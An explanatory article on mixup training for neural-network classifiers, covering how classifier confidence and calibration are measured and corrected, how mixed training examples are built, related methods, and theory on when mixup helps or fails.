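# Mixup: training classifiers on weighted combinations of examples, and what this does to their uncertainty

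## Classifier confidence and how it is checked

Mixup is a way of training classifiers, the machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs or sentences into classes. Each training example is a weighted average of two original examples, and its label is the average of their labels with the same weights. Researchers first used mixup to raise accuracy. Interest in its effect on uncertainty began with *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019), which reported that networks trained this way give probabilities closer to how often they are right. Later experiments complicate that finding. This section explains where a classifier's probabilities come from and how researchers check and correct them.

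### Where confidence comes from

A neural network with K classes turns each input into K numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can take any value. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, as do logits of 12 and 10.

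A training label has the same form as the output, a list of K probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_K$. Most datasets supply one-hot labels, with 1 on the true class and 0 on every other. The cross-entropy loss, $-\sum_k q_k \log p_k$, measures how far the output is from the label. For a one-hot label it reduces to $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Ordinary training adjusts the network to minimise the average loss over the training examples. The papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

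*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) points out that no finite logits can minimize the loss on a one-hot label. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is $p_k - q_k$, the predicted probability minus the label. It is zero only when the two are equal, and finite logits never give a probability of exactly 1. With two classes, a logit gap of 2 in favor of the true class gives a loss of 0.127, a gap of 5 gives 0.0067, and a gap of 10 gives 0.00005. The prediction is correct in all three cases, but the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further mainly by raising its confidence.

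A classifier's confidence can rise during training without a matching rise in its accuracy on new inputs. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tracked a 110-layer ResNet, a deep image network, as it trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the cross-entropy on test images got worse because the probabilities the network gave its choices became less reliable. The ResNet's average confidence was far above its accuracy, while for LeNet, an older five-layer network, the two were close on the same data. Guo and colleagues found that greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a rescaling of the network's internal signals) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) were all associated with worse overconfidence, though they did not claim to have shown causes.

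Thulasidasan and colleagues saw the same drift in another image network, VGG-16, where confidence kept rising after accuracy levelled off. The drift persists in newer models. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked a ResNet, a vision transformer and the language model Llama3-8B. In each, confidence matched accuracy best early in training, and further training improved accuracy only marginally. But not all large networks are overconfident. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image models and found that some of the most accurate, notably those that do not use convolutions, were also among those whose confidence best matched their accuracy. They suspect that architecture matters more than size.

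### Calibration and its usual measure

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence agrees with its rate of success, so that 90% of the predictions it makes at confidence 0.9 are right. With $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \in [0,1].$$

Calibration matters to anyone who acts on a classifier's confidence. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the example of a rain forecast. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and going without one on a wet day incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is at least 0.1. Someone with only an imperfect forecast can apply the same rule if the forecast is calibrated,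 and no other rule based on that forecast alone does better.

Two predictions rarely have exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $n$ is the number of test predictions, $|B_m|$ the number that fall into bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of those that are right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width.

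Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9, of which 80 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.6, of which 65 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10 in the upper bin, which is overconfident, and 0.05 in the lower bin, which is underconfident. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.075. A training method that lowers confidence improves the ECE of an overconfident model, but makes it worse again if it lowers confidence too far. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Average confidence minus accuracy does show the direction (here 0.75 − 0.725 = 0.025, so slightly overconfident), but the gaps in the two bins partly cancel.

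### What a low ECE can hide

A useless classifier can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that if 60% of the examples belong to one class, a model that predicts that class with confidence 0.6 for every input gets a perfect score. Standard ECE also ignores the probabilities of all classes but the top one. It is an average over the whole test set, so it can hide poor calibration in a subgroup. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but badly miscalibrated for a small group with a particular medical history.

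The ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. Inside a wide bin, overconfident and underconfident predictions cancel, which makes the ECE too low. Chance makes it too high when a bin has few predictions. For example, a perfectly calibrated classifier that makes ten predictions at confidence 0.7 gets exactly seven right only about 27% of the time, and any other result counts as calibration error. Minderer and colleagues show that this upward bias is larger for less accurate models and can reverse a conclusion. Among their recalibrated ResNets, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate models had lower or higher ECE.

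Gopalan and Hu give an example with only two inputs, one that always belongs to class 0 and one that always belongs to class 1. A predictor that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 for both inputs has an ECE of zero. If the probability changes to 0.499 for the class 0 input and 0.501 for the class 1 input, both predictions are correct with a confidence of about one half, but the exact ECE rises to 0.499. The binned ECE is still zero with an odd number of bins, because both predictions fall in the middle bin, but it is 0.499 with an even number, because the boundary at 0.5 separates them.

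More careful binning, such as using bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, helps but does not remove the difficulty. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the exact error from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. Lane adds that the measured ECE of a model of fixed quality shrinks as the test set grows. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins or test sets should therefore carry little weight.

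Negative log-likelihood (NLL) needs no bins. It is the cross-entropy on one-hot labels again, this time computed on test examples:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Unlike ECE, NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Suppose one two-class classifier always gives confidence 0.6 and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Both have an ECE of zero, but their NLLs are 0.67 and 0.33. But NLL depends on both accuracy and calibration, so you can't tell from a fall in NLL alone which of them improved. It also penalizes confident mistakes severely. A probability of 0.01 on the true class gives a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.7 for a probability of 0.5. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the one-hot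 label, is also strictly proper but penalizes such mistakes less severely.

### Correcting confidence after training, or during it

Temperature scaling corrects the confidence of a trained model by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.88, but at temperature 2 they become 1 and 0 and give 0.73. Temperatures above 1 lower confidence, and temperatures below 1 raise it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change. Practitioners choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on labelled examples held out from training.

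Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the best temperature $T$ is easy to find, because the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the model makes at least one mistake on the held-out examples. If it makes none, the best temperature is zero, which pushes all confidence to 1. This is a real risk when the held-out set is small. The paper also proves that among all linear transformations of the logits, only temperature scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged.

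Guo and colleagues tried it on image and text classifiers, and a single number removed most of the error in most of them:

| Network | Dataset | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 6.28% | 1.99% |
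| Deep averaging network | 20 News (articles by topic) | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Deep averaging network | Reuters (articles by topic) | 0.85% | 0.91% |

A single temperature cannot correct every error in confidence, though. If the 200 predictions above are between two classes, a temperature of about 1.6 lowers the confidence of 0.9 to the correct 0.8, but it also lowers 0.6 to 0.56, further below the correct 0.65. The ECE falls only from 0.075 to 0.043. Guo and colleagues also assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive, and the correction is not guaranteed to work when they do not.

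Temperature scaling takes so little compute that a comparison of training methods should measure calibration both before and after it. Minderer and colleagues report both, because general over- or underconfidence can hide other differences between models that remain after temperature scaling corrects it.

Label smoothing acts during training. The 2015 Inception paper proposed it as a remedy for the endless push of one-hot labels. It takes a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

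$$q'_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, label smoothing sets the target for the true class to 0.91 and for each of the others to 0.01. The loss is then lowest at a finite logit gap, $\log 91 \approx 4.5$, and increases if the gap widens further. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reports that the method brings confidence closer to accuracy, but that smoothed networks' outputs are less effective for training a second network. The improvement in calibration is not consistent. In experiments by Xie and colleagues with a ResNet-50, label smoothing cut the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.19% to 3.96% but raised it on CIFAR-10 from 3.36% to 3.74%. It also smooths every example by the same amount, regardless of how clear the example is.

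### Ambiguous, unfamiliar or probably wrong

Papers on mixup use the word "uncertainty" for very different situations. An input may be ambiguous, like a handwritten mark halfway between a 1 and a 7, which deserves a probability near one half for each digit however much training data there is. An input may instead be unfamiliar, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a classifier of digits. The softmax probabilities of the ten digits must sum to 1, so no output means "none of these", and the confidence can be high. A prediction may also be likely to be wrong because the network has not learned the pattern that determines the class, even though the input is clear and of a familiar kind. Gopalan and Hu note that a high loss cannot distinguish this last case from real ambiguity, since labels that follow a rule too complex for the model are as hard for it to predict as random ones.

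Researchers use a single number, confidence, as a warning sign in all these situations. Checking calibration on ordinary test inputs directly shows only whether confidence matches, on average, how often predictions are right. It does not test whether a digit classifier is less confident on a shoe than on a digit, or less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well a score separates two groups, such as right and wrong predictions, or familiar and unfamiliar inputs. It is the probability that a random member of the group that should score higher does score higher than a random member of the other group, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means no better than chance.

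In the running example, 80 of the 145 right predictions and 20 of the 55 wrong ones have a confidence of 0.9. Confidence separates the two groups with an AUROC of only 0.59. The temperature of 1.6 improves the ECE but doesn't change the AUROC, because the two confidence levels become 0.8 and 0.56 and stay in the same order. Replacing every confidence with the overall accuracy, 0.725, would reduce the ECE to zero and the AUROC to 0.5. With more than two classes, changing the temperature can also reorder inputs and so raise or lower the AUROC, because the new confidence depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes.

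## How mixed training examples are made

The method got its name and usual form from *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017). Mixup changes only the training examples, not the network, the loss or the optimizer. After training, the classifier receives unmixed inputs.

### One training step

1. Draw a batch of training examples, for instance 128 images, with their one-hot labels.
2. Copy the batch and shuffle the copy, so that each image has a random partner.
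3. Draw a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 from the Beta(α, α) distribution.
4. Average each input with its partner, and each label with its partner's label:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

5. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output on $\tilde{x}$ and the mixed label $\tilde{y}$, and update the network.

The published code fetches two separate batches and mixes every pair with the same λ. Zhang and colleagues report that pairing a single batch with its own shuffled copy works equally well and needs less data loading. The pairing ignores class, so with ten equally common classes, about one pair in ten has two examples of the same class, and the mixed label stays one-hot.

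For example, mixup might combine a photograph of a cat, with weight λ = 0.7, and a photograph of a dog, with weight 1 − λ = 0.3. A pixel with brightness 200 in the cat photograph and 100 in the dog photograph gets 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The result looks like a double exposure in which the cat is the stronger image. Its label is 0.7 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0 for every other class.

Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss on a mixed label splits into two ordinary losses:

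$$-\sum_k \bigl(\lambda y_{i,k} + (1-\lambda)y_{j,k}\bigr)\log p_k \;=\; \lambda\,\bigl(-\log p_{\text{cat}}\bigr) + (1-\lambda)\,\bigl(-\log p_{\text{dog}}\bigr)$$

A programmer can therefore skip averaging the labels, run the network once on the mixed image, and take the weighted sum of the losses for the two original labels. If the network gives the mixture a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", the loss is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.72. An output of 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog" has a loss of 1.39, although the same output on the unmixed cat photograph would have a loss of 0.01. The lowest possible loss on the mixture is 0.61, when the output equals the mixed label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".

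### How even the mixtures are

The Beta(α, α) distribution has a density proportional to $\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}$. It is symmetric about one half, so neither example has an advantage on average. The mixing strength α determines how often the two examples contribute similar amounts:

| Mixing strength α | Average share of the heavier example | Mixtures at least 90% from one example | Mixtures with λ between 0.3 and 0.7 |
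|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 67% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 20% | 40% |
| 8 | 0.60 | under 0.01% | 90% |

At α = 0.2, the density of λ peaks at 0 and 1, and about 42% of mixtures are effectively unmixed, with at least 99% of the weight on one image. At α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. At α = 8, most mixtures are close to even. As α approaches 0, λ becomes either 0 or 1, and mixup becomes ordinary training. As α grows without limit, λ approaches one half, and the network trains only on even averages of two examples. Zhang and colleagues found that in this limit a network could still reach a very low error on the real CIFAR-10 training images, but on ImageNet the training error rose significantly.

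"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" used α = 1 for the CIFAR datasets, 0.2 or 0.4 for ImageNet, where large values led to underfitting, and values up to 32 in experiments with wrong labels. Results reported "with mixup" in two papers may therefore come from models trained on very different examples.

### Vicinal risk minimization

Zhang and colleagues present mixup as a case of a principle that Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, had worked out for much simpler classifiers. The real aim of training is a low expected loss over all the inputs and labels that the classifier may meet, $R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\,dP(x,y)$. Nobody knows the distribution $P$, so ordinary training replaces it with one that puts all its weight on the $n$ training examples. Chapelle and colleagues spread each example over its surroundings, or vicinity, and minimize

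$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int \ell(f(x), y_i)\,dP_{x_i}(x),$$

where $P_{x_i}$ is a distribution around the input $x_i$. If it is a Gaussian of width σ, the method amounts to adding random noise to each input and keeping its label. A width of zero gives ordinary training again.

Training on altered inputs can have the same effect as a penalty on the function. For a linear function with squared error and noise $\varepsilon$ of width σ, the noise averages out to

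$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)+b-y)^2\bigr] = (w\cdot x+b-y)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

which is ridge regression, an old method that penalizes large weights. Chapelle and colleagues also tested the principle on small datasets. With ten training examples from a breast cancer dataset, a linear classifier with a separate noise width for each example had an error of 9.6%, against 11.1% for the better of two support vector machines (a standard linear classifier of the time). With 80 examples the gap was down to 3.7% against 4.0%.

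Data augmentation, such as flipping or slightly rotating photographs, fits the same scheme. It requires some knowledge of the data, because flipping a photograph of a cat leaves its label correct, but flipping a "b" turns it into a "d". Mixup doesn't require this knowledge. Each example's vicinity extends along straight lines to every other example, and the label changes along each line, whereas in Chapelle and colleagues' version the label is fixed.

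It is less clear whether the principle explains why mixup works. Chapelle and colleagues expected good results if the spread-out distribution is close to the real one, or if the set of possible functions is suitably small. Mixup on photographs doesn't obviously meet either condition, because real photographs rarely look like two images blended together, and large networks are flexible enough to memorize their training data.

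### SMOTE, SamplePairing and between-class learning

Interpolating between training examples is older than mixup. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique), from 2002, creates extra examples of a rare class. It takes an example of that class, picks one of its five nearest neighbors in the class, and places a new example at a uniformly random point on the line between them (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*). Both original examples have the same label, so SMOTE doesn't need to mix labels.

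SMOTE remains very popular, and more than 5,000 works cited it in 2025, but the independent studies that Intharah and colleagues review find that such resampling damages calibration. A likely reason is that it makes the rare class more common in training than in use, so the classifier overestimates its probability. Mixup avoids this problem because random pairing keeps the average label equal to the original class frequencies.

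Three groups published ways of mixing random training examples at almost the same time. *Data Augmentation by Pairing Samples for Images Classification* (Inoue, 2018) proposed SamplePairing, which averages two images with equal weights and keeps only the first image's label. With ten classes, a network can't get more than 55% of these labels right, because nothing in the mixture shows which image came first. Inoue therefore switched the mixing off at intervals and for a final stage of training. SamplePairing cut the error of a small network on CIFAR-10 from 8.22% to 6.93%, and from 43.1% to 31.0% when there were only 100 training images per class.

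Discarding the second label sounds like a large departure from mixup, but Huszár (2017), in *mixup: Data-Dependent Data Augmentation*, showed that it need not be. The mixup loss on the cat and dog example is 0.7 times the loss for "cat" plus 0.3 times the loss for "dog". Labelling the mixture "cat" with probability 0.7 and "dog" with probability 0.3 gives the same loss on average. Pairs are random, so one can also always keep the first label and instead draw λ in proportion to its usual density times λ itself:

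$$\lambda \cdot \lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1} = \lambda^{\alpha}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1},$$

which is the shape of a Beta(α+1, α) distribution. At α = 1 the first image then has a weight of two thirds on average. Individual training steps are noisier, but the expected loss is the same. SamplePairing is the case where λ is always one half, and as this argument predicts, Inoue found no difference beyond random variation when giving each of the two labels a weight of 0.5.

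Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada (2017), in *Learning from Between-class Examples for Deep Sound Recognition*, started with sounds, which people can still make out when they overlap. Their method, between-class learning, mixes two recordings from different classes and trains the network to output the mixing ratio, which is the same as λ. They draw this ratio uniformly, as mixup does at α = 1, but mixup can also pair two examples of the same class.

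Averaging two unrelated sounds makes them quieter, so Tokozume and colleagues divide the mixture by $\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$, where $r$ and $1-r$ are the sounds' weights. They also correct for differences in loudness, because a recording with ten times the amplitude of the other dominates the mixture even at a weight of 0.2, and a label of 0.2 would be misleading. On ESC-50, a set of 2,000 recordings in 50 classes, the loudness correction lowered the error from 26.8% to 24.1%, compared with 29.2% for ordinary training.

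"Learning from Between-class Examples for Deep Sound Recognition" doesn't class its method as data augmentation, because the mixtures are unlike anything in the test set. It explains the method geometrically instead. An ordinary network given a mixture of a dog's bark and rain could classify it as a crying baby over a wide range of ratios, which suggests that the region for crying babies lay between the regions for barking and rain. Training the network to predict the mixing ratio penalizes that arrangement. It also penalizes classes whose internal representations are widely scattered, since the mixtures would then overlap with the classes themselves.

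A companion paper, *Between-class Learning for Image Classification* (Tokozume, Ushiku and Harada, 2017), applied the idea to photographs. On ImageNet, mixing combined with longer training lowered the error of one large network from 20.4% to 19.4%, while longer training without mixing did not help. On CIFAR-100, three of five networks improved, but the error of a ResNeXt-29 rose from 17.0% to 18.2%. According to a footnote, the team had presented preliminary image results in July 2017, three months before the mixup paper appeared.

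### Accuracy, and which ingredient produces it

Zhang and colleagues reported that mixup lowered the error of every network they trained on the CIFAR datasets. The error of a PreAct ResNet-18 fell from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. The gains on ImageNet were smaller and increased with longer training. Mixup lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 23.5% to 23.3% when training lasted 90 passes through the data, and from 23.6% to 22.1% when it lasted 200. Small networks may not benefit at all. On a dataset of spoken commands, mixup at α = 0.2 lowered the error of the larger of two networks from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised that of the smaller one, LeNet, from 10.3% to 11.3%.

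To find out which part of the method matters, they trained the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with parts of it changed or removed. They ran each version at two settings of weight decay, because ordinary training works better with the larger and mixup with the smaller. Each error is the median over the last ten passes through the data:

| Training method | Error, weight decay 0.0001 | Error, weight decay 0.0005 |
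|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.53% | 5.18% |
| Mixup, random pairs | 4.24% | 4.68% |
| Mixup, pairs from the 200 nearest neighbors | 4.98% | 5.26% |
| Inputs mixed, label of the heavier image | 5.17% | 5.72% |
| Inputs mixed, random pairs within a class | 5.23% | 5.55% |
| Inputs mixed, nearest neighbors within a class | 5.45% | 5.52% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.05 | 5.25% | 5.02% |
| Inputs mixed, with label smoothing, ε = 0.2 | 4.98% | 5.06% |

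The left column puts ordinary training at a disadvantage, which makes mixing the inputs alone seem to provide part of the gain. When each method gets the weight decay that suits it better, the error is 5.18% for ordinary training, 5.17% for mixing the inputs alone, 5.23% for mixing within a class, and 4.24% for mixup. With 10,000 test images, chance accounts for about 0.2 points in an error rate of 5%, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. Mixup's lead over ordinary training is well outside that range.

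Smoothed labels on mixed inputs bring the error down only to 4.98%, so soft labels alone are not enough. Pairing near neighbors also gives 4.98%, presumably because neighbors often share a class and their labels then stay one-hot. Pairing nearest neighbors within a class corresponds to SMOTE, and Zhang and colleagues note that it brings no noticeable gain. This is hardly a fair test of SMOTE, which was designed for imbalanced classes, because the classes in CIFAR-10 are all the same size.

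Tokozume and colleagues ran similar comparisons. On the sound recordings, labelling each mixture with only its dominant sound produced an error of 26.5%, compared with 24.1% when the labels followed the mixing ratio. On CIFAR-10, single labels gave an error of 6.35%, which was worse than the 6.07% from ordinary training without mixing. Ratio labels gave 5.22%, and mixing only within a class gave 5.98%. These results don't conflict with Huszár's argument, because a mixture that is 70% cat is labelled "cat" only 70% of the time in his version, rather than every time as in the single-label experiments.

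### Why accuracy rises

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to simplicity, because mixup encourages the output to change linearly between training examples, with fewer oscillations. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, tested this by giving the labels different weights from the images. In one version, every mixture contained 70% of the first image, but its label gave 80% to that image's class. In another, they drew the image and label weights independently. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was comparable to standard mixup or better, so the gain cannot depend on an exact match between image and label. The loudness correction in between-class learning shows that a match can still matter for sounds, where the mismatch may be far larger. A similar correction for images made almost no difference.

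Zou and colleagues propose that mixup helps a network learn rare features. If most cows in a dataset are brown and a few are black, a network trained without mixup quickly learns to recognize brown cows. It can then fit the few black ones by memorizing irrelevant details in their photographs. They prove a version of this for a two-layer network and artificial data in which a small fraction ρ of examples carry only a rare feature. Without mixup, the network memorizes the noise in those examples faster than it learns the feature. It gets about half of the rare cases wrong, so its test error is at least ρ/2.01. With mixup, many mixtures contain both a common and a rare feature. Learning the common feature then speeds up learning the rare one, and the test error falls almost to zero.

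According to the theory, this benefit arises early in training, which suggests that mixup could stop before the end. Zou and colleagues trained four networks on CIFAR-10 and switched mixup off three quarters of the way through. All four became more accurate than with mixup throughout. When they stopped mixup early in a ResNet-18, the loss on the training images quickly fell to nearly zero, so the network became highly confident on them. Evidently, a network can keep the gain in accuracy without keeping the moderate confidence it learns from mixed labels.

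### Mixtures of more than two examples, and a current use

The method extends to N examples by drawing their weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates N positive numbers that add up to 1. For two examples, this is the same as using a Beta distribution. Zhang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that mixing three or more examples gave no further gain and took more computation. On the sound recordings, Tokozume and colleagues got an error of 24.1% with mixtures of two classes and 25.3% with mixtures of three. Using two-class and three-class mixtures equally often also gave 24.1%.

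*Perch 2.0* (van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that identifies animal species from sound, trained on about 1.5 million recordings. In an automatic search over training settings, mixtures of two to five recordings with fairly even weights tended to work best. In the second phase of training, when the model also learned from its own predictions, little or no mixing tended to work best. This fits Zou and colleagues' finding that the benefit of mixing comes early in training, although the two phases also differed in other ways.

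In Perch 2.0, every species in a mixture gets an equal share of the label regardless of its weight, because van Merriënboer and colleagues want the model to recognize both loud and faint birds with high confidence. A mixture of two species at weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has a label of 0.5 for each, so the network does not learn to indicate how much of each sound is present.

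## What the mixed labels say about inputs between classes

The argument that mixup improves uncertainty starts from the fact that the ordinary loss depends on the network's output only at the training examples. A network that gives every training cat a probability near 1 for "cat" and every training dog a probability near 1 for "dog" has a loss close to zero, regardless of its output between the two groups. That output may jump from one class to the other, switch much closer to the dogs than to the cats, or pass through "truck" on the way. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) states formally that when the classes do not overlap, any function that gives the right class probability 1 on the data minimizes the ordinary loss, whatever its values elsewhere.

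Mixup places training examples between classes, with labels that shift gradually from one class to the other. The strongest claim for mixup is that these examples provide inputs whose correct probability is 0.7 or 0.5, which one-hot labels cannot do. A network that fits them should be confident near the examples of one class and unsure halfway to another. A real input that is hard to classify should then fall in the region where the network is unsure and get a moderate confidence.

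Networks do learn something like this. *mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with mixup and one without, on points between random pairs of training images. A prediction counted as a miss if it matched neither image's class. The mixup network had fewer misses, and its output changed less steeply with the input. But only the mixup network had trained on inputs like these, so the result is weak evidence about how the networks behave on real photographs.

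### What an unlimited model learns

Several pairs of examples may produce a mixture at the same input $x$, each with a different label, and the network has only one output $p(x)$ for all of them. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the expected loss at $x$ depends only on the average label there:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[-\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log p_k(x)\;\Big|\;\tilde{x}=x\Bigr] = -\sum_k \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde{y}_k \mid \tilde{x}=x\bigr]\,\log p_k(x).$$

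The right-hand side is lowest when the output equals that average. A model with unlimited flexibility therefore learns

$$p^*_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde{y}_k \mid \tilde{x}=x\bigr],$$

the mixed label averaged over all pairs whose mixture lands on $x$, with each pair counted in proportion to how often it lands there. Chidambaram and colleagues derive this for any distribution of λ. They average over a small ball around $x$ and then let the ball shrink, because a mixture usually has no chance of hitting one exact point. Where no mixture lands, the loss still imposes nothing.

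For uniform λ, the lowest possible loss on a mixture averages 1/2 when the two examples differ in class and is zero when they share one. With C equally common classes, the minimum average loss is therefore $(C-1)/(2C)$, or 0.45 for ten classes. *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves this result.

The central claim holds in its ideal form for the simplest dataset, which has one example of class A at position 0 on a line and one example of class B at position 1. Suppose λ is uniform. A mixture at position $x$ contains a share $x$ of the B example, so its label gives B a probability of $x$. The model learns exactly this probability, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 and is one half in the middle.

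Now add a second A example at position 2. Random pairing combines 0 with 1 as often as it combines 0 with 2. The first pair spreads its mixtures over a length of 1 and the second over a length of 2, so at any point between 0 and 1 there are two mixtures of the first kind for every one of the second. The first kind gives B a probability of $x$. The second consists of two A examples and gives B nothing. The average is

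$$p^*_B(x) = \frac{2\cdot x + 1\cdot 0}{3} = \frac{2x}{3}.$$

Close to the B example, the learned probability of B now approaches 2/3 instead of 1. The point where A and B are equally likely moves from 0.5 to 0.75, so the region where B is more likely shrinks by half on that side, and likewise on the other. With three A examples at each end instead of one, the probability of B close to the B example would approach only 0.4.

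At exactly $x = 1$, the unlimited model gives B a probability of 1, compared with 2/3 just to either side. One pair in nine is the B example with itself, which always lands at $x = 1$ with a pure B label, while every other pair has zero probability of landing exactly there. A neural network computes a continuous function, so it can't make this jump. It behaves more as if it averaged the labels over a small neighborhood. For instance, averaging all labels within 0.1 of the B example gives B a probability of 0.86.

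Photographs have thousands of pixels, so the lines joining different pairs of them practically never cross. At almost every mixture, only one pair contributes, and the optimal output is that pair's mixed label. But a network gives similar outputs to similar inputs, so lines that pass close to each other without crossing can still conflict as they do in the example.

### Mixtures that land on real examples

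Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) named this problem manifold intrusion in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*. The data manifold is the set of valid inputs, such as all images that show a digit, and they assume that each valid input has exactly one correct label. Intrusion occurs when a mixture is itself a valid input whose correct label differs from the mixed label. In their example, an even mixture of a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5" looks much like an "8". The mixture is labeled half "1" and half "5", while similar real images are labeled "8". No function can fit both labels, so the model underfits.

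When a mixture of examples from two classes lies on the manifold, its label always conflicts with the correct one, because the correct label puts all its probability on one class and the mixed label splits it between two. In the line example, the conflicting mixtures come from two A examples, so their label is also one-hot, but for the wrong class.

Guo, Mao and Zhang attribute the cases where mixup raises the error to intrusion. With its default strength, mixup failed to improve accuracy on four of their eight image datasets. On 20% of the CIFAR-100 training images, for example, it raised the error from 28.5% to 29.4%, whereas it lowers the error on the full set. Intrusion alone can't easily explain this difference, because mixtures should land on the manifold as often in a random fifth of the data as in the whole.

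Chidambaram and colleagues turned intrusion into a provable failure. Their dataset has the same three points as the line example. They show that for any fixed neighborhood size, however small, a large enough mixing strength α makes the locally averaged optimum assign the B example to class A. They then trained a small network with 512 hidden units on the three points:

| Mixing strength α | Probability of A at 0 (an A) | Probability of A at 1 (the B) | Probability of A at 2 (an A) |
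|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.156 | 0.979 |
| 32 | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.997 |
| 128 | 1.000 | 0.650 | 0.997 |

At α = 1 the network classifies the B example correctly but gives class B a probability of only 0.844, close to the 0.86 from local averaging. At α = 32 it misclassifies the example. As α grows, nearly all mixtures of the two A examples land on the B example, and random pairing draws the two A examples together twice as often as it pairs B with itself. The probability of A at the B example should therefore approach 2/3, and at α = 128 it was 0.650. Chidambaram and colleagues also constructed larger datasets on which mixup fails even at α = 1.

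### When mixup still fits the original examples

The failure can occur only when a training example lies on a line between two others, at least one of which belongs to a different class from it. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that on a finite dataset with no such example, the mixup optimum also minimizes the ordinary loss and is continuous at every training example. If there is such an example, the optimum still gives each training example its correct label, but only through isolated jumps like the one at $x = 1$.

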